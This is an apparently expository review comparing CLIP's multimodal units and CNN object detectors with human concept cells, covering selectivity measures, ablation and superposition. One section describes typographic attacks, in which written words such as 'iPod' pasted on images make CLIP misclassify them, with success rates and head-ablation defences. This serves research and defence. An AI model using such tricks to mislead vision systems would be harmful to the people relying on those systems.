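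Its response to text is therefore different from a patient's response to a spoken name. Goh and colleagues suggested that a match between CLIP's two halves might be analogous to hearing a word, but they found this less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce such matches. The analogy is also weak for single cells, because the halves have separate units and their outputs are compared only at the end. No unit receives both a picture and a caption, whereas the Oprah Winfrey cell responded to both her face and her spoken name.

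Responses to text are also much more common in CLIP than among recorded cells. In the 2005 experiments, only eight of 132 responsive cells and groups of cells responded to both a thing and its name. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery (2024)* reports that an older automatic labelling method gave the label "text" to 168 of the 512 units it covered in the last layer of a smaller CLIP model. These two figures measure different things, but the gap is large. Instead of "text", a newer method could often name the specific word or subject, such as video games.

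Units and cells both respond to associated things. Goh and colleagues found a Barack Obama unit that also responds weakly to Michelle Obama, and a unit for mornings that responds to breakfast. Arruda and Quian Quiroga point out that the Aniston cell, which also responded to Lisa Kudrow, did not respond to the rest of the *Friends* cast. They therefore attribute the link between the two actresses to the patient's own experience.

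CLIP's associations come from what tends to appear together on the internet, and some are prejudices. OpenAI described a Middle East unit associated with terrorism and an immigration unit that responds to Latin America. Human associations can also come from public knowledge. Arruda and Quian Quiroga show a cell that responded to aeroplanes and to Leslie Nielsen, who starred in the comedy *Airplane!*, and a network trained on captions could easily learn the same link. So we can't tell from one such pairing whether personal experience or general knowledge produced it.

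CLIP's training objective explains much of what its units do. A drawing of Spider-Man and a photograph of someone in his costume are likely to have captions containing the same name, so representing the two pictures similarly helps CLIP match them to their captions. Goh and colleagues considered abstract visual units a natural result of aligning pictures with text. They also examined an earlier version of the model that learned to write captions word by word. Its units seemed similar, so the contrastive method is probably not essential for producing them.

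In course notes by Feucht and Bau, Feucht objects that CLIP has to represent meaning to succeed at its task, so its ability to do so is unsurprising. She was surprised that single units respond to some of these meanings, but still found it "a little bit weird" to compare them with Halle Berry cells. She adds that the cells themselves are contentious and that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 study, has since come to doubt that line of work.

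The objection is right about the meanings, but it doesn't explain why single units carry them. CLIP matches images to captions using the whole list of activations, so it could have represented Spider-Man without a dedicated unit, as it apparently does San Francisco.

The comparison is weakest for memory. Concept cells can acquire new responses within a few trials and fire again during recall, whereas CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. A model trained on data from 2019 could not develop a unit for someone who became famous in 2022, however many pictures of that person it processed. CLIP also does not store episodes that it could later recall.

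Goh and colleagues knew about this difference and set it aside. Near the start of their article, they quoted Quian Quiroga, who had told *New Scientist* that the cells are at the far end of a transformation from visual shapes to "conceptual memory-related information". They shortened this to "conceptual information". In a note, they gave the full quotation and explained that they had left out memory because it was less relevant to their work. Memory is irrelevant to whether a unit responds to drawings and names, but Quian Quiroga's next words were about how people "plug visual information into the rich tapestry of memory", which was the part of the result that excited him.

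### The article, the announcement and the press

According to the article's credits, Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh discovered the Spider-Man unit while looking through the pictures that activate each unit. Nick Cammarata drew the connection with the brain, which became "the overall framing of the article". The team thus used the comparison to describe what it had found, and did not record from any brain or test a prediction about one.

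Goh and colleagues wrote that their units differ from what many neuroscientists mean by "grandmother neurons", though they might sound similar, because the units respond to associated things. They also warned that the name "concept neurons", already used for the human cells, might encourage people to overinterpret the artificial ones. They preferred to think of the units as visual versions of topic features, which language models use to represent what a word is about.

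OpenAI's announcement used stronger language. It said that the Spider-Man unit bears "a remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron, and that the discovery gives a clue to what "may be a common mechanism of both synthetic and natural vision systems", namely abstraction. But abstraction describes the result, a similar response to very different pictures, and not the steps that produce it. Two systems can reach the same result by different mechanisms, and the study provided evidence about the steps only in CLIP.

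Kahn's article in *Fortune*, which appeared on the day of publication, went further and linked the units to "grandmother" neurons, the label that Goh and colleagues had set apart. It said that the Halle Berry cell had fired when the patient heard her name, although the patient had read it. It also reported that CLIP seemed to have no unit for "city" or "California", whereas OpenAI had said only that San Francisco didn't break down neatly into such units. Kahn did mention that many units responded to several different kinds of thing.

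### A meerkat labelled "iPod"

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, noticed that it was learning to read and suggested that written words might make it misclassify images. Goh and colleagues call this use of text a typographic attack. When they wrote "iPod" eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.4%. Paper labels on real objects often caused misclassification too.

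To measure how often the attack succeeds, they put words at the same eight positions on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They counted a success when the category they were aiming for became CLIP's first choice, and left out pictures that CLIP had already put in that category. These results are for a simple classifier trained on CLIP's activations:

| Text added | Intended category | Pixels changed | Success |
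|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers found some of these words by looking at what single units respond to. One unit responds to piggy banks and also to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign. Studying units helped the researchers predict a mistake that ordinary accuracy tests had not revealed.

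The attack shows a drawback of this kind of invariance. If a unit responds alike to an iPod and to the word "iPod", its activation doesn't indicate which one is in the picture. People have a mild version of this problem in the Stroop test, where they are slower and make more mistakes when naming the ink colour of a word like "green" printed in red. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and found a very high error rate, which they linked to its inability to slow down for harder cases.

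A cell that responds to both Halle Berry and her name has the same ambiguity, but readers don't mistake a name for a person. Other cells must therefore preserve the difference, and the brain must use it. CLIP's vision half also represents some of this difference, since it has units that respond to features of text, such as words ending in "-ing". The attack succeeds because that information doesn't stop the written word from influencing the category CLIP chooses.

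Later research on versions of CLIP that process images with a transformer found much of this influence outside single units. These models split a picture into patches and treat each as a token. An extra token, called the class token, collects information from the patches and provides the output. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict either the object or the added word from the class token after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

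Attention heads carry information about text in a picture to CLIP's class token. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much attention they paid to the text, then switched them off one after another, keeping only the changes that helped. Removing at most about a tenth of the heads' contributions to the class token raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a set of 100 ordinary ImageNet categories fell by less than one point. A CLIP model can therefore lose much of its response to text and still recognise objects, so its visual recognition doesn't depend on the written name.

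In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the weakness persists in larger models that use CLIP to process images before answering questions about them, and reduced it by switching off similar heads. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper about attacks on household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

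### CLIP and scans of the hippocampus

The discovery of multimodal units soon led Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, 2022) to test whether CLIP predicts activity in the human hippocampus better than models that learned from pictures or text alone. They used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of five healthy people, which measure blood flow as an indirect sign of brain activity. Each person had seen 50 pictures, 35 times each.

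A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and gives one value per voxel, so voxels can't be matched directly to units. Choksi and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs of pictures, they calculated how different the two patterns of activity were in the brain and how different they were in a model. A model fits well if the pairs that differ most in the model also differ most in the brain.

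Across the whole hippocampus, different participants' response patterns didn't agree at all, so any comparison would have been meaningless. The researchers therefore kept only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, where there was some agreement. CLIP did not fit these voxels significantly better than ResNet, a comparable model trained only on pictures, possibly because there were only five participants. When the researchers grouped the models by type, the multimodal group fitted the hippocampal responses significantly better than the visual group or the language group, and as well as any model could, given the differences between participants.

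This result applies to multimodal models as a class, and its cause is uncertain. CLIP trained on hundreds of times as many pictures as ResNet did, and *The perceptual primacy of feeling* warns that such an advantage could come from the amount of data instead of the language. When that study compared models trained on the same pictures, the ones trained with language still did better, but at predicting people's emotional responses to pictures, not activity in the hippocampus. Two of Choksi and colleagues' other multimodal models trained on a much smaller collection than CLIP, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

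Even a perfect fit would not show that single units match single cells. Arruda and Quian Quiroga say that fMRI cannot detect the responses of concept cells, because a voxel adds together the activity of neighbouring cells that respond to unrelated things. Choksi and colleagues also acknowledge that their scans cannot identify such cells. Their participants saw only pictures, not written or spoken names, so the experiment did not test the invariance that makes a cell or a unit multimodal.

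Another reason is that networks with and without selective units can have the same distances between their activation patterns. Suppose one network has a unit for cats and a unit for dogs, so that a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a dog (0, 1). In a second network, both units respond to both animals, with (0.71, 0.71) for a cat and (0.71, −0.71) for a dog. The distance between cat and dog is 1.41 in both cases, so an analysis based on these distances cannot tell the two networks apart. Choksi and colleagues mainly used a correlation-based measure, which also cannot detect this kind of mixing of units when it preserves each picture's average activation.

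Good fits are also common. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* used the same method to compare nine image networks, ranging from 8 to 201 layers, with a visual area of the human brain. After training and some fitting, all nine predicted that area's activity well. If such different networks can all fit, a good fit is weak evidence of what any one unit does.

Electrode recordings are a more direct test. *Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) used them to compare multimodal models with unimodal ones, but had too few electrodes deep in the brain for firm results there. In *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, Cao, Brunner and colleagues (2025) recorded single cells in the amygdala and hippocampus. They showed 15 patients 500 pictures from 50 categories and compared 874 cells with the last convolutional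 layer of ResNet.

They first tested whether a cell's firing followed a weighted sum of the network's features. A cell that mirrored one unit would be a simple case, with zero weight on every other unit. Only 3.2% of the cells passed, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. About 10% instead responded to objects that look alike, sometimes from several categories, like the "feature neurons" that the same group reported for faces. These results are evidence against a unit-by-unit match between these cells and ResNet, but they do not rule out a match with CLIP, whose last layer has units of a kind that ResNet may lack.

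In a follow-up, *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that activity at 85 of 201 visually responsive recording sites in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, followed weighted sums of a network's features. Hardly any sites in the medial temporal lobe showed this pattern. Each site averages the activity of many cells, so this isn't a match between single neurons and single units either. The result suggests that image networks resemble the visual areas more than the medial temporal lobe, where researchers find concept cells.

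### Research on CLIP's units since 2021

Later studies confirmed that CLIP's units often follow meaning more than appearance. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models? (2024)* cites research from 2022 that found features for death and for music, which responded to pictures that did not look alike. *Color in Visual-Language Models (2025)* repeated the Stroop test on CLIP, examined which units were active, and found some that respond to both a colour and its name. Some of these were in earlier layers than the one Goh and colleagues had focused on.

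Research on the transformer versions of CLIP has made single units look less important. Gandelsman and colleagues found that many units represent the same thing, so removing one reveals little because others make up for it. They therefore traced what each unit contributes to the output through the attention heads in later layers. When they replaced all of one layer's contributions of this kind with their averages, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the units themselves with their averages, which let later layers compensate, it fell only to 52.3%.

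Measured in this way, each unit has a significant effect on fewer than 2% of pictures. The responsive cells in the 2005 study were about as selective, responding on average to 2.8% of the pictures shown. But the pictures that a unit affects often have little in common. The descriptions that best matched one unit included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the folds on a bullmastiff's neck. Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to fool CLIP by generating pictures that contained things unrelated to a category but represented by the same units.

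These results show that Goh and colleagues' 2021 figure of 76% interpretable units doesn't apply to CLIP models in general. They don't contradict that figure, since the two studies examined different layers of different kinds of network and used different methods. Some researchers no longer start from units. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders (2025)* describes small additional networks trained on the residual stream at every layer of a CLIP model. These networks split each list of activations into features, only a few of which are active at once, and a feature can be a direction across the whole list.

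## Object detectors in image classifiers

CLIP learned from captions, which often name the things in a picture. Units that respond to particular objects also appear in networks whose training labels never mention those objects. Some researchers call these units object detectors. Others think the name is too strong, because whether a unit qualifies depends on the measure used, and because the network may not use the unit's response to the object.

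### Objects that nobody labelled

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a convolutional network trained to sort 2.4 million photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The labels named only the scene. To find out what the network relied on, they deleted objects from photographs one by one, always choosing the object that mattered least to the score for the correct scene, until the network got the scene wrong. In 87% of bedrooms, the bed was among the objects that remained.

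They then looked for units that responded to objects. For each unit, they took the 60 of about 200,000 images that activated it most strongly and kept only the part of each image that caused the response. Online workers named the theme the pieces shared and marked any that didn't fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of the pieces, the researchers' standard for a clear label.

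In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects. Several units often detected the same object: 15 responded to buildings and six to lamps, each to a different type. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). Training therefore seems to produce units for whatever helps with the task.

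### Matching units to labelled objects

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the labelling. They used images in which people had already marked about 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, materials and colours. They likened their procedure to the one Quian Quiroga and colleagues used on brain cells, since both record responses to many known things.

For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above this level make up the unit's active region. They compared this region with the region of each concept:

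score = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

If the active region covers 100 pixels, a lamp covers 150, and they share 50 pixels, the score is 50/200, or 25%. Bau and colleagues added up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing, and called a unit a detector if its score for some concept was above 4%.

The method keeps scores low, so this threshold is less lenient than it sounds. Suppose sky covers 5% of all pixels. The active region covers only 0.5%, so even if every active pixel showed sky, the score would be just 10%. A score of 4% would mean that 42% of the active pixels showed sky, far above the 5% expected by chance. But for a small object that covers 0.5% of all pixels, a score of 4% means that only about 8% of the active pixels fall on the object. Bau and colleagues defend the threshold by pointing out that changing it doesn't alter which networks have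 more detectors. That justifies using the threshold to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling a particular unit a lamp detector.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are more interpretable than random combinations of units. An earlier study had found the two equally interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early and much-studied image network, they replaced the 256 units with 256 random mixtures of them. They chose mixtures that the next layer could undo exactly, so the network's accuracy did not change. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

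Concepts therefore line up with single units much more than they would by chance. This fits the earlier argument that non-negative outputs favour representing one quantity per unit. But a network can be accurate without this alignment. When Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations, it had far fewer detectors and slightly higher accuracy, 50.5% instead of 50.0%.

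### One unit, several verdicts

Neuroscientists measure selectivity in many ways, from simple ratios to detailed statistical tests. Lado (2025) notes that the limits of neural data make these measures hard to compare systematically. In an artificial network, a researcher can compute every measure for the same unit.

One common measure is class-conditional mean activation selectivity:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

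Here m₁ is the unit's mean activation for its preferred class of images and m₂ is its mean for all other images. The result is 0 if the two means are equal and 1 if only the preferred class activates the unit. Another measure is precision, the share of strong responses that belong to the class. It depends on which responses count as strong, and Zhou and colleagues counted only the top 60.

Suppose a researcher tests a unit on a million images, 1,000 from each of 1,000 classes. Its mean activation is 10 for lighthouses and 0.5 for everything else, so its selectivity is (10 − 0.5)/(10 + 0.5), or 0.90. The researcher then sets an activation threshold that 800 of the 1,000 lighthouse images pass, along with 4,995 (0.5%) of the other 999,000 images. The precision is therefore 800/5,795, which means that only about 14% of the images that pass the threshold show lighthouses.

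The precision is low because lighthouses are rare. If half the test images were lighthouses, the same unit would have a precision above 99%. An experimenter with a hundred pictures, as in the recordings from patients, could easily miss the false alarms. The unit could still be useful to the network in combination with others. If a second unit had the same rates and made its mistakes independently, both would pass the threshold for 640 lighthouses and about 25 other images, which is a precision of 96%.

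Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared such measures on AlexNet. They used about 720,000 images that the network had classified correctly, and 5,210 units from its last three hidden layers. In the last of these layers, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a mean activation selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit in an earlier layer looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies on the first two measures below and like a poor one on the others:

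| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Mean activation selectivity | 0.92 |
| Monarchs among the 60 strongest responses | 59 of 60 |
| Share of all Monarchs among those 60 | 59 of 1,241 (5%) |
| Monarchs that didn't activate the unit at all | 72 of 1,241 (6%) |
| Images of other things among those above the best threshold | more than 99% |

The best threshold maximises the share of Monarchs above it minus the share of other images above it. (The other figures for this unit imply that the 99% in the last row should be slightly lower.) None of the 5,210 units responded more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside that class. The closest was another Monarch unit, but only 8% of Monarchs activated it more strongly than every non-Monarch image did.

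The mean-based measure is particularly unreliable. One unit scored 0.94 although only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to the class. Another scored 0.81 for both maypoles and chainsaws. Many images don't activate a given unit at all, so its mean activation for images outside the class can be close to zero, and then even a modest mean for images in the class produces a high score.

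Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other network designs. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but no unit had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most. Only 300 of the 100,000 test images showed buses, so 58 is nearly 200 times the number expected by chance. Such a unit provides a lot of information about buses even though it often responds to other things.

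In another experiment, volunteers looked at artificial images designed to activate a unit strongly and decided whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for 59% of AlexNet's output units, but for fewer than 5% of the hidden units. This result doesn't directly contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that 60% of units were interpretable, because their workers could also name colours and textures.

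Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers, but they concede that how selective a unit must be to count as one is "a terminological point". One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should respond to most images of the class and to more of them than of anything else. At its threshold, the lighthouse unit meets the first condition but not the second.

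Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers on this study, defends grandmother cells, so his side of the dispute might have hoped for a different result. Three years earlier, in *Using single unit recordings in PDP and localist models* (Bowers, 2017), he had called it a "striking finding" that deep networks often learn highly selective units. His group did find perfectly selective units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, when the networks had to hold several words in memory at once.

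Bowers's explanation is the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity that arises when several distributed patterns are active together. In the earlier example, a cat, a dog and a horse each activate a different pair of three units, so any two together activate all three units. Giving each thing its own unit avoids this ambiguity. AlexNet has to identify only one thing at a time, so it may not need such units. Gale and colleagues caution that the recurrent networks were also much smaller, which might explain the difference instead.

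### Removing units to see what changes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from several image networks to test whether selective units mattered more than others. In networks that sorted small pictures into ten categories, selective units mattered less. The rank correlation between a unit's mean activation selectivity and the damage from removing it was −0.43. Almost all of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) notes that most units had little effect on accuracy and that the important ones were as likely to have ambiguous responses as clear ones.

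The flaws in the mean-based measure may have hidden some of the relationship. But *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020) also reports that deleting a selective unit slightly improved accuracy, while deleting non-selective units reduced it. Networks with both kinds of unit nevertheless performed best.

In other experiments, removing units had the effect their labels suggested. Feucht and Bau describe work from 2020 in which Bau and other researchers removed a single "snow" unit from a scene classifier, which lowered its accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. In a network that generates pictures of churches, removing 20 "tree" units deleted more than half of the tree pixels. Activating "door" units added extra doors in plausible places but not, for example, in the sky, so the effect of these units depends on what the rest of the network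 is doing.

Both sets of results can be right because the researchers measured different kinds of damage. Morcos and colleagues measured overall performance. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) contrasts this with a 2018 study by Zhou and others, who measured each class separately and found that accuracy on particular classes depended mainly on a few units.

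Suppose a classifier has 400 equally common categories, and removing the snow unit lowers accuracy on ski resorts by 10 percentage points but doesn't affect the other categories. Overall accuracy falls by 10/400, or 0.025 points. Removing a unit that responds to edges might lower accuracy by 0.1 points in every category, and therefore overall, which is four times as much. The snow unit is more selective and less important overall, but far more important for ski resorts. This could also explain why the negative correlation came from early layers, where units respond to simple patterns that most categories share.

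As with CLIP's units, removing a single unit can be misleading when units are redundant. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time if it has unit A, unit B or both, and 50% of the time if it has neither. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the accuracy, although the network needs one of them to stay at 90%. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) address this by removing many combinations of units and calculating Shapley values, a measure from game theory. A unit's Shapley value is the improvement from adding it, averaged over every order in which the units could be added. In this example, A adds 40 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so A and B each have a value of 20.

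*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes a study that confirmed the result of Morcos and colleagues for single units but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when the researchers removed many units at once. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar contrast in a language model, where removing a direction shared by many units did much more damage than removing one unit.

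Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removed whole groups of units. They trained AlexNet to tell images apart without labels, then used a standard set of test pictures to find units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's final activations to identify what was in each image, and counted it as correct if the right answer was among its top five.

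When Prince and colleagues removed all the face units, accuracy on the ten worst-affected categories fell by an average of 53 percentage points. Removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same categories by about two points. Random groups of the same size produced no such differences between categories. The groups were large, however. In one layer, 36% of the units were selective for one of the four kinds of picture.

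Categories that activated a group more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when the group was removed. This doesn't hold for every network. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) reports that in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features inhibited the correct classification.

A different approach is to discourage selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out that removing a unit after training tests a network that has already learned to rely on that unit. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore added a term to the training objective that rewarded or penalised selectivity. Penalising it could improve accuracy, and rewarding it reduced accuracy. So networks can perform well with units that are less selective, but this doesn't show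 what selective units do in an ordinary network.

Similar problems arise in animals. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe experiments on a brain region involved in the song of zebra finches. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage there soon recover. The sudden loss apparently disturbs other circuits that could otherwise support singing without the region. If removing a part makes performance worse, that shows the part matters under those conditions, but not what it normally does.

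### Selective units and selective brain areas

The human brain has areas that respond most strongly to faces, bodies or scenes. Prince and colleagues used their groups of selective units to predict brain scans of these areas. Predictions from the face units alone had a correlation of 0.58 with one face area's responses to 515 photographs. The researchers allowed only positive weights, so they could not improve a prediction by subtracting the activity of a unit that responded to scenes.

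Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, made a stricter comparison with scans from the same collection. They found units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in all 35 trained networks they tested, but none of 20 untrained networks passed that test. They then averaged the responses of each group of units to the 515 photographs and compared the averages with the scans of eight people.

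After correction for noise, the typical correlation between one person's face area and another's was 0.98, and the correlations for body and scene areas were just as high. Even the best network's correlations with the brain were 0.25 to 0.32 lower. For example, its face units exaggerated the difference between human and animal faces, and people in a scene reduced the response of the brain's scene area much more than that of the network's scene units.

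Like Prince and colleagues, Dipani and Ratan Murty fitted weights to predict the scans. Selective units alone predicted the scans much less well than the whole layer, and removing them from the layer made little difference to the predictions. The two studies are compatible, because a group of units can predict part of an area's response without matching it or being the only source of the information. Neither study compares a unit with a cell, since brain scans can't pick out single cells.

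Hu and colleagues cite the newer study as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its importance for a network's task. This claim goes beyond what the study tested, because Dipani and Ratan Murty removed units to see how well the rest predicted brain scans, not how well the network recognised images.

### Whether a unit represents a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks may learn human concepts but argues that the evidence that they store them in single units is "very weak". On his definition, part of a model represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies, and removing or changing that part removes or changes the concept's role in the prediction.

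Freiesleben first objects that units barely meet the first condition. Even the best examples in Network Dissection overlap with their concept by only 30%, and the threshold is 4%. Because the method restricts the active region to 0.5% of positions, low overlap is weaker evidence than he suggests. But Gale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without using overlap, so the objection doesn't depend on the threshold.

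He also points out that up to 37 units in one network match the concept "airplane". This is a good argument against one unit per concept, but not against units that specialise in aeroplanes. Many units could each specialise in the same concept, just as each of the 18,000 mother cells in Lettvin's story could respond only to a mother.

For the second condition, Freiesleben cites the 2018 ablation study by Zhou and others. By his account, removing individual units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably reduce the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes only slightly. That doesn't follow, because if the units can compensate for one another, removing just one will do little damage even when the group is essential, as with units A and B above. The large losses that Prince and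 colleagues found make his prediction doubtful, although they studied a different network and much broader groups.

Their results also give Freiesleben some support. The categories most affected by the loss of the face units included several dog breeds, as well as seat belts and cradles, which often appear in pictures with people. The units therefore did more than the label "face" suggests. The 1,000 categories did not include human faces, so the experiment couldn't show whether the network had lost the ability to recognise them.

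Freiesleben says he would accept that a network represents human concepts in this way if individual units responded to the concepts and removing those units destroyed the concepts' role in its predictions. The snow unit falls well short of this standard, since the classifier without it still recognised most of the ski resorts it had recognised before. Groups of units come closer to meeting the standard. A direct test of his guess would be to remove all 37 aeroplane units at once and check whether the network could still recognise birds and helicopters.

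## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Many units in image classifiers are not object detectors because they also respond strongly to other things. Sometimes those things are related, like the spiders and superheroes that activate CLIP's Spider-Man unit. A polysemantic unit responds to things with no apparent connection, such as parts of cats and parts of cars. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write that units with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

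Simulations give some idea of why networks learn selective units in some conditions and polysemantic ones in others. Two research groups use "superposition" to explain their results, but they mean different things by the word.

### Remembering several words at once

In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) argued that selective units help a network hold several things in memory at once. Such units avoid the superposition catastrophe, in which distributed patterns form an ambiguous blend. The University of Bristol's announcement of the study (2014) gives the example of separate units for "Rachel", "Monica" and "Joey", which can all be active without ambiguity.

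The researchers trained recurrent networks with 200 hidden units on made-up words such as "gus" and "diq". A network received a list of words one at a time and then had to activate the output units for all of them, in any order. Each network trained on lists of a single length, either one, three, five or seven words. Afterwards the researchers presented single words and recorded every hidden unit.

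Networks that had learned words one at a time used distributed codes, in which each unit responded to many words. After training on longer lists from a vocabulary of 30 words, more units responded to only one word. With a vocabulary of 300, there were more words than hidden units, and no unit was selective for a word. Some units were instead selective for a letter after training on lists, about 6 with lists of three words and about 28 with lists of five or seven. No units were selective for a letter after training on single words.

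There are reasons to be careful with this result. The networks trained on seven-word lists from the large vocabulary were only about 20% accurate. Later simulations of the same task found no units this selective and no effect of list length. They also showed that networks with large random starting weights have more selective units before any training, so the starting weights may have contributed to this result.

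In a follow-up, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information in a selective manner?*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) made the task harder by having the network recall the words in order and spell each one out from its letters. This also let them test it on words it had never seen. They measured a unit's selectivity for a letter as its lowest activation for any word with that letter minus its highest for any word without it. They counted units that scored above 0.1, along with a few that responded to everything except one letter.

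| Training | Vocabulary | Letter-selective units | Recall of new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 30 | 0 | 81% |
| Single words | 300 | 0 | 100% |
| Lists of up to nine words | 30 | 0 | very poor |
| Lists of up to nine words | 300 | 33 | very good |

Lists drawn from a vocabulary of 30 words had produced selective units in the 2014 study but did not here, so having to remember several words was not enough. Bowers and colleagues think the network trained on 30 words resolved ambiguous blends by outputting the familiar words that fitted best, which worked for familiar lists but failed for new words. With 300 words, too many familiar combinations fitted the same blend for this to work, so the network learned separate units for letters.

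The researchers then removed the selective units one at a time. Removing a unit that responded to a letter caused errors on about 25% of the words with that letter and almost none of the others. But a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of the effect of removing it. Removing the most selective unit in the network, which scored 0.99 for the letter "i", had no effect. Another "i" unit, which scored 0.42, was essential for every word that contained the letter. Redundancy among the "i" units may explain this difference, but removing the only unit selective for "x" also had no effect.

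### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues asked how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement they call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction, and the dimensions are the numbers in which it stores features. In their simplest example, a small network compresses five features into two numbers, then applies a rectifier to its output and is trained to recover all five. Errors on some features count more than errors on others during training.

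The network stored more features when each was present less often. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in opposite pairs, so that one feature in a pair made a number positive and the other made it negative. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions spread out like the corners of a pentagon.

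Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. If each has length 1, the overlap between neighbours is cos 72°, or 0.31, and the overlap between any other two is cos 144°, or −0.81. Suppose that only feature 1 is present, with strength 1. To read out the features, the network compares the two stored numbers with each of the five directions. This gives 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its neighbours (features 2 and 5) and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each and rectifies the results, only feature 1 remains. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

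| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the network's output omits both features that are present and includes one that is absent. A better readout would not help, because features 1 and 3 together produce the stored numbers 0.19 and 0.59, and feature 2 alone, with a strength of 0.62, produces the same two numbers.

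Such errors do little harm to the network's performance if they are rare. If each of five features is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others, only 8% of inputs contain more than one, compared with 81% if each feature is present in half of inputs.

Superposition makes units polysemantic. In the pentagon, feature 1 changes the first stored number by 1, features 2 and 5 by 0.31, and features 3 and 4 by −0.81, so this number responds to all five. Elhage and colleagues wouldn't call it a neuron, because no activation function applies to it and any other pair of axes would work equally well. They reserve the word for units in layers with a privileged basis, where something in the design, usually an activation function applied to each unit separately, makes features tend to line up with the units. Even in these layers, features can't each have their own unit if there are more features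 than units.

The example is tiny, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far such results apply to real networks. But it shows that polysemantic units can be a good solution rather than a failure of training.

### Overlap in storage and overlap in time

Overlapping codes cause problems in one set of simulations and save units in the other. Both results depend on how often things are active together. A network that holds seven words at once constantly has to represent blends, so it benefits from separate codes, while features that seldom coincide can share units. When features become common, the pentagon disappears and the most important features each get their own dimension.

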